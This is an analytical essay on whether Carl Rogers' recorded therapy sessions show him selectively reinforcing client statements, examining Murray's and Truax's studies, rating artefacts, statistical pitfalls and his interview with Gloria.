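# Selective Reinforcement in Carl Rogers' Recorded Therapy Sessions and the Possibility of Non-Directive Listening

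## Non-directive listening and what would count against it

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, held that a therapist could understand and accept whatever a client said without steering the client. Edward Murray in 1956 and Charles Truax in 1966 analysed Rogers' recorded sessions. They reported that he responded more favourably to some kinds of statement than to others, and that most of the favoured kinds became more frequent.

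Rogers (1902–1987) began as a child psychologist in Rochester, New York. He became a professor at Ohio State University in 1940, moved to the University of Chicago in 1945 to start a counseling center, and went to the University of Wisconsin in 1957. UC Santa Barbara Library's *Guide to the Carl R. Rogers Collection HPA Mss 32* (1999) dates the beginning of his method of therapy to 11 December 1940, when he addressed the University of Minnesota's psychology honors society. He first called the method non-directive, then client-centered, and later person-centered. "Non-directive" has more than one sense, but it basically means that the therapist does not steer what the client talks about or concludes.

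### What the therapist was to do and to avoid

In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, a talk to psychiatric staff in Topeka, Kansas, Rogers (1946) told counselors to refrain from questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. Their main task was to convey that they understood and accepted the client's attitudes, which they did mainly through reflection, a restatement of what the client had said or seemed to feel. Acceptance involved "neither approval nor disapproval". The client decided which troubles to explore, how often to come, when to drop a subject that had become too painful, and when therapy was over. Rogers contrasted this approach with a psychoanalytic book of the same year by Alexander and French, who advised therapists to plan a strategy, vary the frequency of interviews and give patients directives about their daily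 lives.

Reassurance can also steer a client. If a client says that he is worthless and the therapist answers that of course he isn't, the therapist has taken a side, and the client may conclude that the therapist would rather he said something different about himself. Rogers wanted the client to be free of that kind of pressure too. He insisted that the method was not a "subtle way of guiding the client while pretending to let him guide himself".

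In the same talk, Rogers claimed that the course of therapy was predictable. Clients first pour out their feelings, then reach insights, then make choices and act on them. He cited an analysis of several cases by his colleague William Snyder as the best scientific description of that sequence. Rogers explained the regularity by growth forces inside the client, which the therapist released as a catalyst would. Another possible explanation, less flattering to therapists, is that they valued insight and constructive plans and encouraged them in client after client without noticing. Insight should increase during therapy under either explanation, so the increase alone cannot show which is right.

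### Warmth without conditions

By the 1950s Rogers put more weight on the therapist's attitudes than on any technique. In 1957 he proposed that three attitudes, offered to a troubled client who perceives them at least slightly, were necessary and sufficient for constructive change in personality. Bozarth, Zimring and Tausch, in *Client-Centered Therapy*, reproduce his definitions:

- Empathy, or empathic understanding, is sensing the client's private world as if it were one's own, without ever losing the "as if".
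- Unconditional positive regard is a warm acceptance of each aspect of the client's experience as part of that client.
- Genuineness, which Rogers also called congruence, is being oneself in the session, with an accurate awareness of what one is actually experiencing.

Unconditional positive regard extends to *each* aspect of the client's experience, so a therapist who offers it does not respond more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others. Suppose a client says one week that she has begun to understand her temper, and the next week that she hates her brother and sees no reason to stop. Rogers' therapist accepts her equally both times. If he warmed to the insight and cooled at the hatred, his regard would be conditional, and she could learn the condition. A therapist who responds warmly to 60 of every 100 insights should therefore respond warmly to about 60 of every 100 complaints,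 and the same applies to any other statement class, meaning any category into which coders might sort what clients say. A contingent response is one whose warmth, empathy or form depends on the class of the preceding statement.

Unequal rates would not prove that the therapist's regard was uneven, because regard, as Rogers defined it, is something the therapist experiences, and a coder hears only what the therapist expresses. A defender could say that the acceptance stayed constant while its expression varied. But the client also has only the expression to go by, and the theory requires the client to perceive the regard. A stronger defence is that Rogers (1959), in *The Theory of Psychotherapy*, asked only that the client perceive the therapist's regard and empathy "at least to a minimal degree". A therapist could be uneven and still meet that requirement. Uneven warmth would then be evidence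 against the claim that the therapist leaves the direction to the client, but not evidence about whether the therapy helps.

Rogers' theory also requires the therapist to be genuine, which makes non-directive listening harder. In Shostrom's training film *Three approaches to psychotherapy* (1965), where Rogers interviews a woman called Gloria, he introduces his method by first asking whether he can be real in the relationship. A real listener is sometimes pleased by what he hears and sometimes bored by it. If he shows his pleasure, his warmth depends on what the client has just said, but hiding it makes him less real. Rogers' solution was for the therapist to feel the same acceptance throughout, which is hard to sustain for an hour.

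### Why recordings made the claim testable

A therapist's own notes are poor evidence of whether the therapist favoured some client statements over others, because therapists cannot write down a preference they have not noticed. Other people can look for one in a recording. They sort the client's statements into classes, rate the therapist's responses for warmth or approval, and compare the ratings across classes. Ideally, the raters do not know which statement came before each response, so that their own view of the statement does not affect their ratings.

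Rogers himself supplied the material for such checks. UC Santa Barbara Library describes him as the first therapist to record sessions with clients and offer them for study. His *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942) contained the sessions of a client he called Herbert Bryan. According to *Carl Rogers als Psychotherapieforscher* (Korunka, Nemeskeri and Sauer, 2001), this was the first publication of a complete course of therapy from recordings. Rogers annotated the transcript heavily. *Non-directive Therapy and Directive Narration*, a 2026 conference paper on these published cases, points out the irony that his footnotes direct readers toward precise conclusions about a therapy meant to avoid directing clients. By the autumn of 1947, the Chicago center had about twenty fully recorded and transcribed cases. A catalogue of Rogers' own work, cited in *Analysing Carl Rogers's Psychotherapy* (Zhang,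 2026), lists 158 session transcripts with 51 clients.

Rogers used the recordings to correct himself. Guenther (2022), in *Um, mm-h, Yeah*, argues that hearing themselves on phonograph records let Rogers and his colleagues adjust their part in the session, and eventually changed their ideal of good listening too. By 1946 Rogers was saying that the Bryan case contained "vestiges of subtle directiveness" which he and his colleagues had since dropped. So he accepted that a transcript could show a therapist steering. Because he had already conceded this about the Bryan case, only steering in later sessions would contradict his account of his own progress.

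Rogers' students had already counted non-directive responses. Bozarth and colleagues report that Snyder, in a 1945 study of 48 interviews from six cases, classed 63% of the therapists' responses as non-directive, and that Julius Seeman found 85% in ten later cases. These percentages describe the form of the responses, such as reflection or advice, but not what each response followed. A therapist could score 100% and still reinforce selectively, for example by reflecting every hopeful remark with evident interest and every bitter one in a flat voice.

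Recording may change how therapists behave. *Manifest Reactions of Patients and Interviewers to the Use of Sound Recording*, a 1956 paper by Lamb and Mahl, includes a survey of the Yale psychiatry department. Of the 40 respondents who did therapy and had recorded it, 52% felt that they worked differently while recording, and 35% said they became self-conscious about technique and more careful. These are self-reports from a single department, and there is no evidence that they apply to Rogers. If recording did make him more careful, though, he would presumably have kept closer to his principles, and any favouritism in the recordings would be harder to attribute to carelessness. The filmed interviews call for more caution because, as Zhang notes, they were produced to demonstrate his methods, and little is known about how the clients were chosen.

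### Reinforcement, and three claims to keep apart

Reinforcement is a response to a behaviour that makes the behaviour more frequent. Suppose a woman tells stories at dinner with friends. They laugh at the ones about her boss but are only polite about the ones about her garden, and after a few months most of her stories are about her boss. Her friends didn't plan this, and she may not have noticed it. If the laughter caused the change, it reinforced the stories about her boss, and the reinforcement was selective because her friends laughed only at those stories. Laughter that didn't change which stories she told would not be reinforcement, even if she enjoyed it.

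To show that a therapist selectively reinforced a client's statements, an analyst must show that the therapist responded differently to different kinds of statement, that the favoured kinds became more frequent, and that the therapist's responses caused the increase. An analyst can establish one of these without the others, and they bear on different parts of Rogers' theory.

If the therapist responded differently to different kinds of statements, that would count against unconditional regard even if the client's talk never changed. The evidence has to concern what the therapist does after particular statements, and averages over a whole therapy can mislead. In an invented example, a client makes 100 statements early in therapy and 100 late. Early on, 10 of the statements are insights, and the therapist responds warmly to 40% of insights and 40% of other statements. Later, 40 are insights,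 and he responds warmly to 70% of each kind because the two people know each other better. When the two stages are pooled, he has responded warmly to 64% of the insights (32 of 50) and 52% of the other statements (78 of 150). The pooled figures wrongly suggest that he favoured insights, because more of the insights came in the later stage, when he was warmer about everything.

**The favoured kinds become more frequent.** Rogers predicted this too, and read such trends as signs of growth. Korunka and colleagues summarise Seeman's results from the ten Chicago cases: over the course of therapy, statements of problems declined, statements of insight and understanding increased, and positive attitudes became more common relative to negative ones. If the kinds that the therapist favoured rose while those he treated neutrally stayed flat, reinforcement would be a more plausible explanation. That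 pattern still wouldn't settle the question, because a client-centered therapist would probably favour the same kinds that his theory expects to grow.

If the therapist's responses caused the increase in certain client statements, that would count against the claim that the client sets the direction. Recordings are weakest as evidence on this point, because the influence may run the other way. A client who is getting better for reasons outside therapy may say more hopeful things, and the therapist may respond more warmly as a result. Looking at what clients say immediately after a response helps somewhat. In a 1950 study that Bozarth and colleagues describe, Bergman found that clients tended to abandon self-exploration after a counselor's interpretive or structuring statement, and to continue it or reach an insight after a reflection of feeling. Client-centered therapists could take this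 as support for reflection, but it also suggests that a counselor's response affects what the client says next, as reinforcement requires. However, Bergman did not control when counselors reflected and when they interpreted, and they may have interpreted mostly when clients already had little more to say. Ruling that out takes an experiment in which the researcher controls when and how the listener responds.

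### One remark, two accurate reflections

A therapist can steer a client even with accurate reflections. Suppose a client says that her sister wants her to move home and look after their father, that she supposes she should, and that she had only just started to like her life in the city. The therapist might answer, "You feel you ought to go," or "You've only just begun to enjoy the life you have here." She said both things and could agree with either answer. After the first, she will probably talk about what she owes her father, while after the second she may talk about her friends, her work and what she would lose. The therapist's choice of answer could therefore lead her to describe a rather different problem ten minutes later.

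A therapist who reflects both halves still chooses what to reflect. "You feel torn" makes the conflict the subject, although the client had not called it a conflict, and it leaves out the sister whose request started it. Only word-for-word repetition would leave nothing out, and a client would soon find that intolerable. Rogers' own method also told therapists what to select. In 1942, as Bozarth and colleagues note, he told them to respond to the feelings clients expressed rather than to the content, so a good client-centered therapist would respond to the guilt or the reluctance and not to the arrangements for the father's care.

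Some of Rogers' recorded replies add to what the client said or take up only part of it. Zhang transcribes a session in which a client, Kathy, says that she feels very frightened of new relationships with men. Rogers answers that a man's death had made her aware of her fear of new relationships. He stays close to her words but adds that she is *aware* of the fear, and this awareness becomes something for her to think about. Zhang finds that such restatements invite agreement and turn a new insight into a topic, while Rogers' "mm hmm" keeps the client's account going. *The Psychotherapy of Carl Rogers* discusses two other interviews, in which the clients, Dadisi and Philip, each laid out all their concerns in the first five minutes. Rogers took up some of what they said and missed the rest.

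A therapist can respond to only part of a remark without engaging in selective reinforcement. He favours neither side if he follows the client's own emphasis, or if he responds to what she says about her duty as often as to what she says about her new life. If he chose her new life nine times in ten, whatever she stressed, he would be favouring one side. Each reply would still be accurate, so someone would have to count his choices across the transcript to detect the preference.

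## Murray and Truax on Carl Rogers' own cases

Herbert Bryan, the client in Rogers' 1942 book, saw his counselor eight times. The psychologist Edward Murray drew on those interviews in *A Content-Analysis Method for Studying Psychotherapy* (1956), a monograph presenting a way to code what therapists and clients say. He sorted the client's statements into classes and noted where the therapist approved or disapproved. Murray reported that the approved kinds of statement became more common during the therapy and the disapproved kinds less common.

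Karl's *Completed Psychotherapies* (1967), a doctoral thesis from Michigan State University, names independence and intellectual defenses as two classes for which Murray found this pattern. A client expresses independence when he says, for instance, that he will choose his own job whatever his father thinks. He uses an intellectual defense when he theorises about neurosis to avoid saying he is frightened. Of the two, the therapist presumably approved of independence, since Rogers wanted clients to direct themselves.

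The therapist may have discouraged intellectual defenses just by following Rogers' rule of responding to feelings rather than to content. Suppose a client gives a short lecture on repression and the therapist responds only to the client's distress, saying, "It's upsetting to talk about this." If he does this every time, the client can learn that he responds to feelings but not to theories. A counselor who followed the rule would therefore produce some of the selectivity that Murray reported, even if he disapproved of nothing the client said.

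Murray's finding concerns Rogers only if Rogers was Bryan's counselor, as later writers have usually assumed. Rogers did publish and annotate the interviews as an example of his method. Whoever the counselor was, Murray's analysis mostly supports Rogers' 1946 admission that the case contained some steering.

Karl also reports that, in Murray's data, clients' statements about the therapist increased faster when the therapist responded actively than when he responded passively. Reinforcement could explain this, but so could the fact that a therapist who says more gives the client more to comment on. For example, if he offers an opinion, the client may well ask where it came from, and a coder will count the question as a statement about the therapist.

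Hartzell (1967), in *A Preliminary Study of Nurturant and/or Aggressive Therapists' Responsiveness*, used a version of Murray's scheme that the psychologists Winder and Bandura had modified, in which coders record whether the therapist approached or avoided a topic. A therapist can approach a topic without approving of it, as when he asks a client to say more about hating his brother but dislikes the hatred. Approach and approval could each make the client talk about his brother more often, so a coder who looks only for approval can miss a good deal of steering.

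By the early 1960s, learning theorists, who explain behaviour by its rewards and punishments, expected to find therapists steering clients in every kind of therapy. Karl reports that in 1963 Albert Bandura and Richard Walters doubted that therapists who professed unconditional acceptance achieved it. They thought such therapists expressed approval and disapproval in many subtle ways. Karl replied that therapists who followed learning theory might be just as guilty. He also cites London's 1964 warning that a therapist could unintentionally teach clients his own moral values.

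### Truax's ratings of one long therapy

Charles Truax looked for such subtle approval in Rogers' own work. Miller's *MI and Psychotherapy* (2012) describes him as a student of Rogers who was encouraged by Israel Goldiamond, a behavioural psychologist. Truax published the results as *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966).

Truax took excerpts from 20 sessions. Each excerpt contained a statement by Rogers, the client's next statement, and Rogers' reply to it. Five psychotherapists who didn't know Truax's hypotheses rated Rogers for empathy, warmth and directiveness, and rated the client's statement on nine scales. These nine scales served as the statement classes, so a single statement could score high in several classes.

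Truax then compared the two sets of scores. If Rogers' replies were warmer after more insightful statements, for example, he was responding differentially to insight. Truax also checked whether the client's scores changed over the course of therapy. The remarks in the table are invented examples of each class.

| Statement class | A remark that would score high | Did Rogers respond differentially? |
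|---|---|---|
| Learning to tell one's feelings apart | "I'm not angry with my brother. I envy him." | Yes |
| Ambiguity | "It's all sort of, you know, a lot." | Yes, in favour of less ambiguous statements |
| Insight | "I pick fights with him when I feel ignored." | Yes |
| Similarity to the therapist's style | "I guess some part of me feels shut out." | Yes |
| Problem orientation | "I want to work out why his visits go wrong." | Yes |
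| Catharsis | "I hate him! I've hated him for years!" | No |
| Blocking | "I was going to say... no, it's gone." | No |
| Anxiety | "My heart pounds when he phones." | No |
| Negative rather than positive feeling | "Nothing he does gives me any pleasure." | No |

Rogers responded differentially to five of the nine classes, and four of those five increased during the therapy. Truax concluded that selective reinforcement probably occurs in client-centered therapy, contrary to what Rogers believed.

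The five favoured classes mostly describe a client who is doing the work of therapy well, in that she speaks clearly, distinguishes one feeling from another, and stays with the problem. The other four mostly describe what she feels and how easily she expresses it. Rogers was not measurably warmer after cheerful remarks than after bitter ones, or less empathic when the client was anxious. A client could apparently say that she hated her brother without getting a less warm reply, but she would get a better reply if she said it clearly and wondered why she felt that way.

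That is a more limited failure than Rogers rewarding what he liked to hear, and how serious it is depends on which rating varied. Unconditional positive regard requires the therapist to be equally warm whatever the client says. It doesn't require equal empathy, because any listener will understand some remarks better than others. A therapist who misses the point of a confused remark hasn't withdrawn his acceptance. Differences in warmth therefore count directly against Rogers' claim, but differences in empathy count against it only if the therapist tried harder to understand some statements than others.

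Directiveness is harder to interpret. A client who feels lost may welcome a directive reply, while another may resent it as an intrusion. A rating of how directive Rogers was therefore doesn't show whether this client experienced the direction as a reward.

### How Miller describes the study

Miller developed motivational interviewing, a counseling method that deliberately uses reflection and questions to strengthen a client's own reasons for change. His paper began as a 2008 talk to trainers of the method. He discussed Truax because motivational interviewing's deliberate steering is hard to reconcile with Rogers' refusal to steer, and Truax's evidence suggested that Rogers had been steering too.

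Many people will know Truax's study only through summaries like Miller's, which is wrong or loose in a few places. Miller refers to 20 of Rogers' own sessions, which a reader might take to mean 20 clients. Truax's abstract describes a single long and successful case, so the 20 sessions are presumably a sample from one client's therapy. If so, they show only how Rogers behaved with that client, which is much weaker evidence of a general habit than sessions with 20 clients would have been.

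Miller also says the favoured statements increased over the course of the session, whereas Truax reported increases over the course of therapy. An increase within an hour would be stronger evidence of reinforcement, because a client is unlikely to recover in that time. Over a long therapy, she has time to recover, leave a bad job, or get used to talking about herself.

Miller's account differs most from Truax's on what Rogers favoured. Miller says that Rogers appeared to reinforce statements that "favored change and positive self-regard". None of Truax's nine classes covers whether the client wants to change. Insight and problem orientation come closest, but a client can see exactly why she stays in a bad marriage and still intend to stay. The class closest to positive self-regard is negative rather than positive feeling, and Rogers did not respond differentially to it. Miller's wording makes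 Rogers sound like an early motivational interviewer, but Truax's classes suggest that he favoured clear and searching talk, whatever the client was deciding.

### Could the raters have produced the pattern?

Truax's raters didn't know his hypotheses, so they can't have adjusted their scores to suit him. But a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises the rating of another, could still have produced a pattern that he would read as favouritism. A therapist who thinks an excerpt shows a good moment in therapy may give the client a higher score for insight and Rogers a higher score for empathy. The two scores will then rise and fall together even if Rogers treated every remark alike.

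Averaging five raters doesn't remove this problem, and can make it worse. Suppose that half the excerpts strike every rater as good moments, and that each of these excerpts gets one extra point on both the client's scale and the therapist's. Suppose also that the true quality of the client's remark and the true quality of the reply are unrelated and each vary with a standard deviation of half a point, while each rater's random error has a standard deviation of one point. The variance that the halo adds to both scores is 0.25. For a single rater, the false correlation is

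$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.25 + 1} \approx 0.17.$$

Averaging five raters cuts the variance of the random error from 1 to 0.2, but leaves the shared halo as it was:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2} \approx 0.36.$$

The correlation doubles because the raters agree more closely, and part of their agreement is shared error. Five psychotherapists are fairly likely to share this kind of halo effect, since their training gives them similar ideas about what a good moment in therapy sounds like.

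Raters can often judge warmth from the voice alone, so the client's statement can be hidden from them when they rate the reply. To judge empathy, they need the statement, because they can't tell whether Rogers understood a remark without knowing what it was. Having one group rate the client's statements and another rate the replies could reduce the halo effect, but the second group would still need to see the statements to judge empathy. Ratings of warmth are better evidence than ratings of empathy because they can be better protected from the halo effect and bear more directly on what Rogers claimed.

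The link between high empathy and one of the favoured classes, similarity to Rogers' own style of speech, could be partly an artefact of how reflection works. If the client already talks like Rogers, his reflections will sound closer to her words, and a rater may well score them as more empathic. It is easier to reflect "Some part of me feels shut out" convincingly than a remark full of slang from someone who would never talk about "some part of me".

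### Clear statements are easier to understand

Even if the raters were perfectly accurate, there could be another explanation, because a listener understands a clear remark more easily than a vague one. In a hypothetical therapy, a client makes 100 statements, 50 clear and 50 vague. Raters score the therapist's empathy high after 40 of the clear statements and 20 of the vague ones. The client also becomes clearer during the therapy because she is less nervous and has told the story before.

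| | Clear statements | High empathy after them | Vague statements | High empathy after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15 | 12 | 35 | 14 |
| Second half | 35 | 28 | 15 | 6 |
| Whole therapy | 50 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

In this example, the therapist's replies had no effect on how clearly the client spoke. The therapist scores high after 80% of clear statements and 40% of vague ones in both halves, so the gap doesn't come from pooling two different stages. Clear statements more than double. An analyst who expected selective reinforcement would therefore find what he was looking for, because the therapist favoured clarity and clarity rose.

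High-empathy replies rise from 26 out of 50 in the first half to 34 out of 50 in the second because the client gives the therapist more that is easy to respond to. The therapist's way of responding has not changed, but the analyst could also wrongly conclude from these data that he has become more skilful.

The example shows only that the two findings together don't establish reinforcement. Rogers may still have been reinforcing clarity, because unequal responses can reinforce a behavior regardless of their cause. A client who notices that her therapist understands her only when she speaks plainly may start to speak plainly, even if he was trying equally hard all along.

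Looking at what the client said next would help show whether the empathic replies had an effect. In the second half of the example, 28 clear statements got a highly empathic reply and 7 did not. If the client's next statement was clear about as often in both cases, the empathic replies made no immediate difference, but if it was clear far more often after those replies, they may have made one. Seven cases are too few to settle much, but a long therapy would supply hundreds.

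*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, an observational study of 1,573 sessions, looked at this kind of next-turn link. Therapists' empathy had a small but consistent association with how much clients disclosed in the next turn, and with the direction of the emotion they expressed. The sessions weren't Rogers', and something else may explain the association, such as a topic that makes both people more open. Still, its small size suggests that a single empathic reply doesn't usually change much.

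Small effects could still add up. Suppose each empathic reply to an insight made every later statement 0.05 percentage points more likely to be an insight. The change would be too small to notice from one turn to the next, but 400 such replies would add 20 percentage points. This assumes that the effect lasts, which can't be determined from the association between one turn and the next. A weak association is therefore compatible with either strong reinforcement or no reinforcement over a long therapy.

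### How much can nine classes show?

Truax's nine classes and three ratings of the therapist give 27 possible correlations. If Rogers' replies had nothing to do with the client's statements, and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two of the 27 would look significant anyway. That does not justify dismissing the whole result. If a class counts as favoured when any of its three correlations is significant, and the tests are independent, each class has about a 14% chance of qualifying by luck, and five or more of the nine would do so in about one in 200 studies.

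But the tests are not independent. A client who says "I see now that I'm not angry with him, I'm hurt, and I cover it up by picking fights" is speaking clearly, distinguishing two feelings, showing insight and talking about the problem. A rater would give that remark high scores on at least four of the favoured scales. The five favoured classes may therefore be closer to one or two, measured several times, and the four that increased may reflect a single improvement in how the client talked. If so, increases in four of five classes are much weaker evidence than they seem.

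The four classes that Rogers treated evenly also test the reinforcement account, which gives no reason for them to change. The account was wrong about one of the classes he favoured, so it can be right about at most eight of the nine. The table shows how often chance would produce a score at least as good, depending on how many of the evenly treated classes stayed flat. The coin comparison gives each prediction an even chance of being right. The shuffle comparison keeps the number of classes that changed but picks at random which of the nine they were.

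| Evenly treated classes that stayed flat | Correct predictions | A coin does as well | A shuffle does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 8 of 9 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 of 4 | 7 of 9 | 9% | 17% |
| 2 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 25% | 40% |

Coin flips would score at least seven out of nine about one time in eleven. The shuffle is the fairer comparison because it allows for the fact that many things may change during therapy whatever the therapist does. By that standard, seven out of nine would be unremarkable. All these figures also treat the classes as separate, which makes the result look stronger than it is if several of them overlap.

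Twenty sessions are also too few to show that a class stayed flat. If each session contributes one score, the correlation between score and session number must be about 0.44 or more to reach the 5% level. A real trend with a correlation of 0.3 would be missed about three times in four. Rogers may also have been slightly cooler toward anxious or bitter remarks, which he appeared to treat evenly, by an amount too small to detect in excerpts from 20 sessions. The failure to find a difference is encouraging for his side, but it doesn't prove that he accepted negative feelings equally.

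Where in the hour an excerpt comes from also matters. Karl coded ten-minute segments from 330 recorded interviews with 25 clients and found that some kinds of content were much more common in certain parts of a session. Clients might, for instance, complain about their week at the start of a session and reflect on it later. If an analyst took early excerpts from the first sessions and late excerpts from the last ones, reflection would appear to increase over the therapy. Sampling every session at the same point, or at random points in enough sessions, guards against this.

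### Why the client's statements might have changed anyway

Truax chose a successful case, which made increases in insight and clarity more likely, because clients who benefit from therapy often understand themselves better and describe their problems more plainly by the end. If each class had a two-thirds chance of rising in any successful therapy, independently of the others, at least four of a given five would rise about 46% of the time. An unsuccessful case would be a useful comparison. If Rogers favoured the same five classes with a client who didn't improve, and they didn't rise, his responses would look less like the cause of the increases in the successful case. A defender of reinforcement could reply that his responses weren't rewarding to the second client.

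Similar trends appear in other therapists' cases. In Seeman's ten Chicago cases, insight rose and positive attitudes increased relative to negative ones. In Truax's case, Rogers didn't respond differentially to positive and negative feeling, so selective reinforcement wouldn't explain a rise in positive feeling. If positive feeling rises anyway in client-centered therapy, something else must be able to change how often clients make a given kind of statement, and it might also affect insight. The comparison is loose, since Seeman studied different clients, whose therapists may have favoured cheerful talk in ways that Rogers did not.

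Karl's own data show another such trend, with hostile content falling significantly across his clients' first, middle and last sessions. Their therapists may have discouraged hostility, but the clients may equally have become less angry, or have run out of new things to say about the people who had angered them. Because his results conflicted with other people's, Karl concluded that researchers shouldn't generalise from a single sample to a larger population.

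Learning theory can also explain how a client's talk changes without selective reinforcement. Karl summarises Bandura's 1961 argument. A client says something that makes him anxious or guilty, and the therapist does not withdraw, disapprove or criticise. When this happens repeatedly, the anxiety fades, which psychologists call extinction. The therapist can treat all remarks alike, since he only has to accept the frightening ones along with the rest. As the client becomes less afraid, he can say things he used to avoid, probably more clearly, and may reach insights that fear had blocked.

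Extinction fits well with Rogers' belief that acceptance freed clients to explore what they had kept hidden, though the term comes from his critics' vocabulary. Looking at which statements change most could help distinguish it from selective reinforcement. Extinction should most affect statements that were frightening to begin with, whichever ones the therapist favoured, while selective reinforcement should most affect the statements he favoured, even if they had never frightened the client. Similarity to the therapist's style is perhaps the best item in Truax's list for testing this, because few people are afraid of saying "I guess some part of me feels".

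Imitation could also explain the changes in style. People who talk together for a long time pick up each other's phrases, so a client who hears Rogers talk tentatively about feelings, session after session, may come to talk that way too. This would happen even if Rogers were just as warm when the client spoke differently. A strict believer in non-directive therapy might still object to this influence, but it would be influence by example, and Truax's claim was about reinforcement.

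### What one case can establish

Truax's reliance on one client is a weakness, but how serious it is depends on the conclusion. If Rogers had claimed that he always responded evenly, one well-measured case of uneven responses would refute him. One case can't refute the weaker claim that a therapist *can* respond evenly, but Rogers' failure makes it less believable, because he had more practice than almost anyone and more reason to get it right. The therapy also succeeded, which suggests that perfectly even responses aren't necessary for success.

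Showing that Rogers habitually favoured certain statements would require evidence from more clients, which is available. According to PCE World's *Transcripts of Carl Rogers' therapy sessions* (2006), the editors Barbara Brodley and Germain Lietaer compiled 189 transcripts of his sessions for research and teaching. If he favoured the same classes of statement with many clients, the preference was probably his own, but if he favoured clarity with one and catharsis with another, he may have been adapting to each of them. "Selective" would then describe that adaptation rather than a general preference.

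More recordings wouldn't be enough to establish the causal claim. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, written from within the behavioural tradition, criticises social reinforcement researchers of the 1950s and 1960s for often deciding in advance what would count as a reinforcer, regardless of who gave it, who received it or in what setting. The psychologist B. F. Skinner defined reinforcers by their effect, so nobody can identify one beforehand. Truax's argument is open to a similar complaint. Empathy and warmth are plausible rewards for most clients, but some people find warmth embarrassing and respond by changing the subject. Truax would have needed separate evidence that this client wasn't one of them.

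The same review points out that Skinner strongly promoted research on single individuals. A behavioural researcher who studies one person usually changes the reward and watches what happens. He might respond warmly to insights for several sessions, then equally to everything, then warmly to insights again. If the client's insights rose, fell and rose again with the warmth, recovery would be a poor explanation, because people don't usually recover and relapse whenever a researcher changes how he responds. Truax had only recordings in which Rogers' warmth and the client's progress had changed together, or not, for reasons that neither of them controlled.

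## Later analyses of Rogers' taped and filmed interviews

Truax had matched each of Rogers' replies to the client's statement before it. Researchers who coded Rogers' other interviews mostly just counted the kinds of reply he gave. Barbara Brodley, a client-centered therapist who co-edited the transcripts of his sessions, counted how often he responded empathically and whether this changed in his later years. Her co-author Brody wrote a 1991 doctoral dissertation on ten of his interviews. A count like Brodley's can show whether Rogers did what he told other therapists to do, and would have revealed it if he had often given advice. But like the earlier counts by Rogers' students, it leaves out what the client had said before each reply.

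### What counts as an empathic response

The category is broad. In *Client-Centered Therapy – What Is It? What Is It Not?*, Brodley includes literal restatements, summaries, metaphors, guesses at what the client is trying to express, some questions, and gestures. A response belongs in the category if the therapist's only purpose is to check his understanding. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott et al. (2023) find the word "reflection" somewhat misleading because many of these responses are more complex than a paraphrase.

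Coders have to infer a therapist's purpose, and some replies can be classified in more than one way. In the last minutes of the 1965 interview with Gloria, which survive on audio but are not in the film, she told Rogers that since her divorce she had gone out only with flippant men she didn't respect. Rogers suggested that she was slapping her father in the face, though he said he wasn't sure the phrase was appropriate. Gloria answered that she didn't mean to. One coder might accept his suggestion as a tentative guess at her meaning, since she had said earlier that she almost gloated when she wrote to tell her father she was a waitress. Another might call it an interpretation, which Rogers had told counselors to avoid.

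Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), citing a 1990 paper by Brodley and Brody, report that by some accounts at least 70% of Rogers' responses were to meaning rather than feeling, although people usually call his method reflection of feeling. If a client says that his parents left the farm to his brother without asking him, "You're hurt" responds to the feeling, and "To you, it meant your opinion didn't count" responds to the meaning.

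This figure suggests that Rogers responded to meanings most of the time, which makes it less likely that Bryan theorised less because his counselor responded only to feelings. However, Rogers may have worked differently around the time of the Bryan case, and a counselor can respond to what an event meant to a client without responding to the client's theory about it.

Rogers' aims changed. In his introduction to the Gloria film, in PCE World's transcript, he says that being real with a client had become increasingly important to him over the years. After the interview he added that when he is deeply involved, he finds himself voicing inner experiences that seem unconnected to the conversation but usually turn out to matter to the client. If a therapist does this more often, a smaller share of his responses will be empathic, even if he understands his clients as well as ever.

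Comparisons of early and late interviews also have to allow for a change of setting. The PCE World volume for 1951–57 consists mostly of sessions from continuing therapy, including the 22nd with a Mr. Bik and several from around the 60th with a Mr. Necta. All four interviews in the volume for 1984–85 took place before a group. A therapist who is also demonstrating his method to an audience may well say more about himself than he would in the 60th session with a private client. If the share of empathic responses fell between those periods, the presence of an audience could explain part of the decline.

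### What Rogers picked up from Gloria

Brodley's definition has a safeguard, because if the therapist is really checking his understanding, the client can tell him he is wrong. Gloria corrected Rogers in this way. She had told him that she wanted either to be perfect or to stop needing to be, and he answered that he heard it a little differently, that she wanted to *seem* perfect. She said that this wasn't what she felt and that she wanted to approve of herself. Rogers dropped his version and restated hers.

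The safeguard doesn't work against accurate reflections that take up only half of what the client said.

Gloria had lied when her nine-year-old daughter asked whether she had slept with a man since the divorce. She came to the interview wanting Rogers to tell her whether the truth would harm the girl, but he wouldn't decide for her. Later she told him about leaving her husband. She had wanted to for years, and when she finally did, it felt right and she had no conflict about it, although some unhappy things followed. Everyday decisions were much less clear and brought many conflicts, and she asked him whether that was natural.

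Rogers said he expected it was, and then told her that "you know perfectly well the feeling within yourself" when something is right for her. He took the certainty she had described in one big decision and presented it as a feeling she could recognise in herself more generally. His reply left out the unhappy consequences and, apart from the brief reassurance, the everyday conflicts that had prompted her question. He had murmured agreement while she spoke of both, so she could tell that he had heard. She agreed with his reply at once, and said that she missed that feeling at other times.

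This reply can reasonably be defended. Gloria had introduced the story of her marriage as the most outstanding thing, so Rogers was arguably following her emphasis. He had also taken up her conflict in his two previous replies, and it would be odd to expect every reply to cover everything. He did not stop her from returning to the subject. A moment later she said that she often ignores the feeling and goes ahead anyway, and that the times when she follows it are a kind of utopia. Rogers answered that she must feel whole in those utopian moments.

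That was his third reply in a row about her inner sense of what is right, and it left out the many times she overrides that sense. Gloria was moved by it and began to talk about her father. For the rest of the recording, she didn't return to the question of what to tell her daughter. This did not trouble Rogers, who said afterwards that she had been looking for something a good deal deeper than an answer to her questions about sex and her daughter. He may have been right, but a therapist who thinks one subject is deeper than another has a reason to encourage the client to talk about it.

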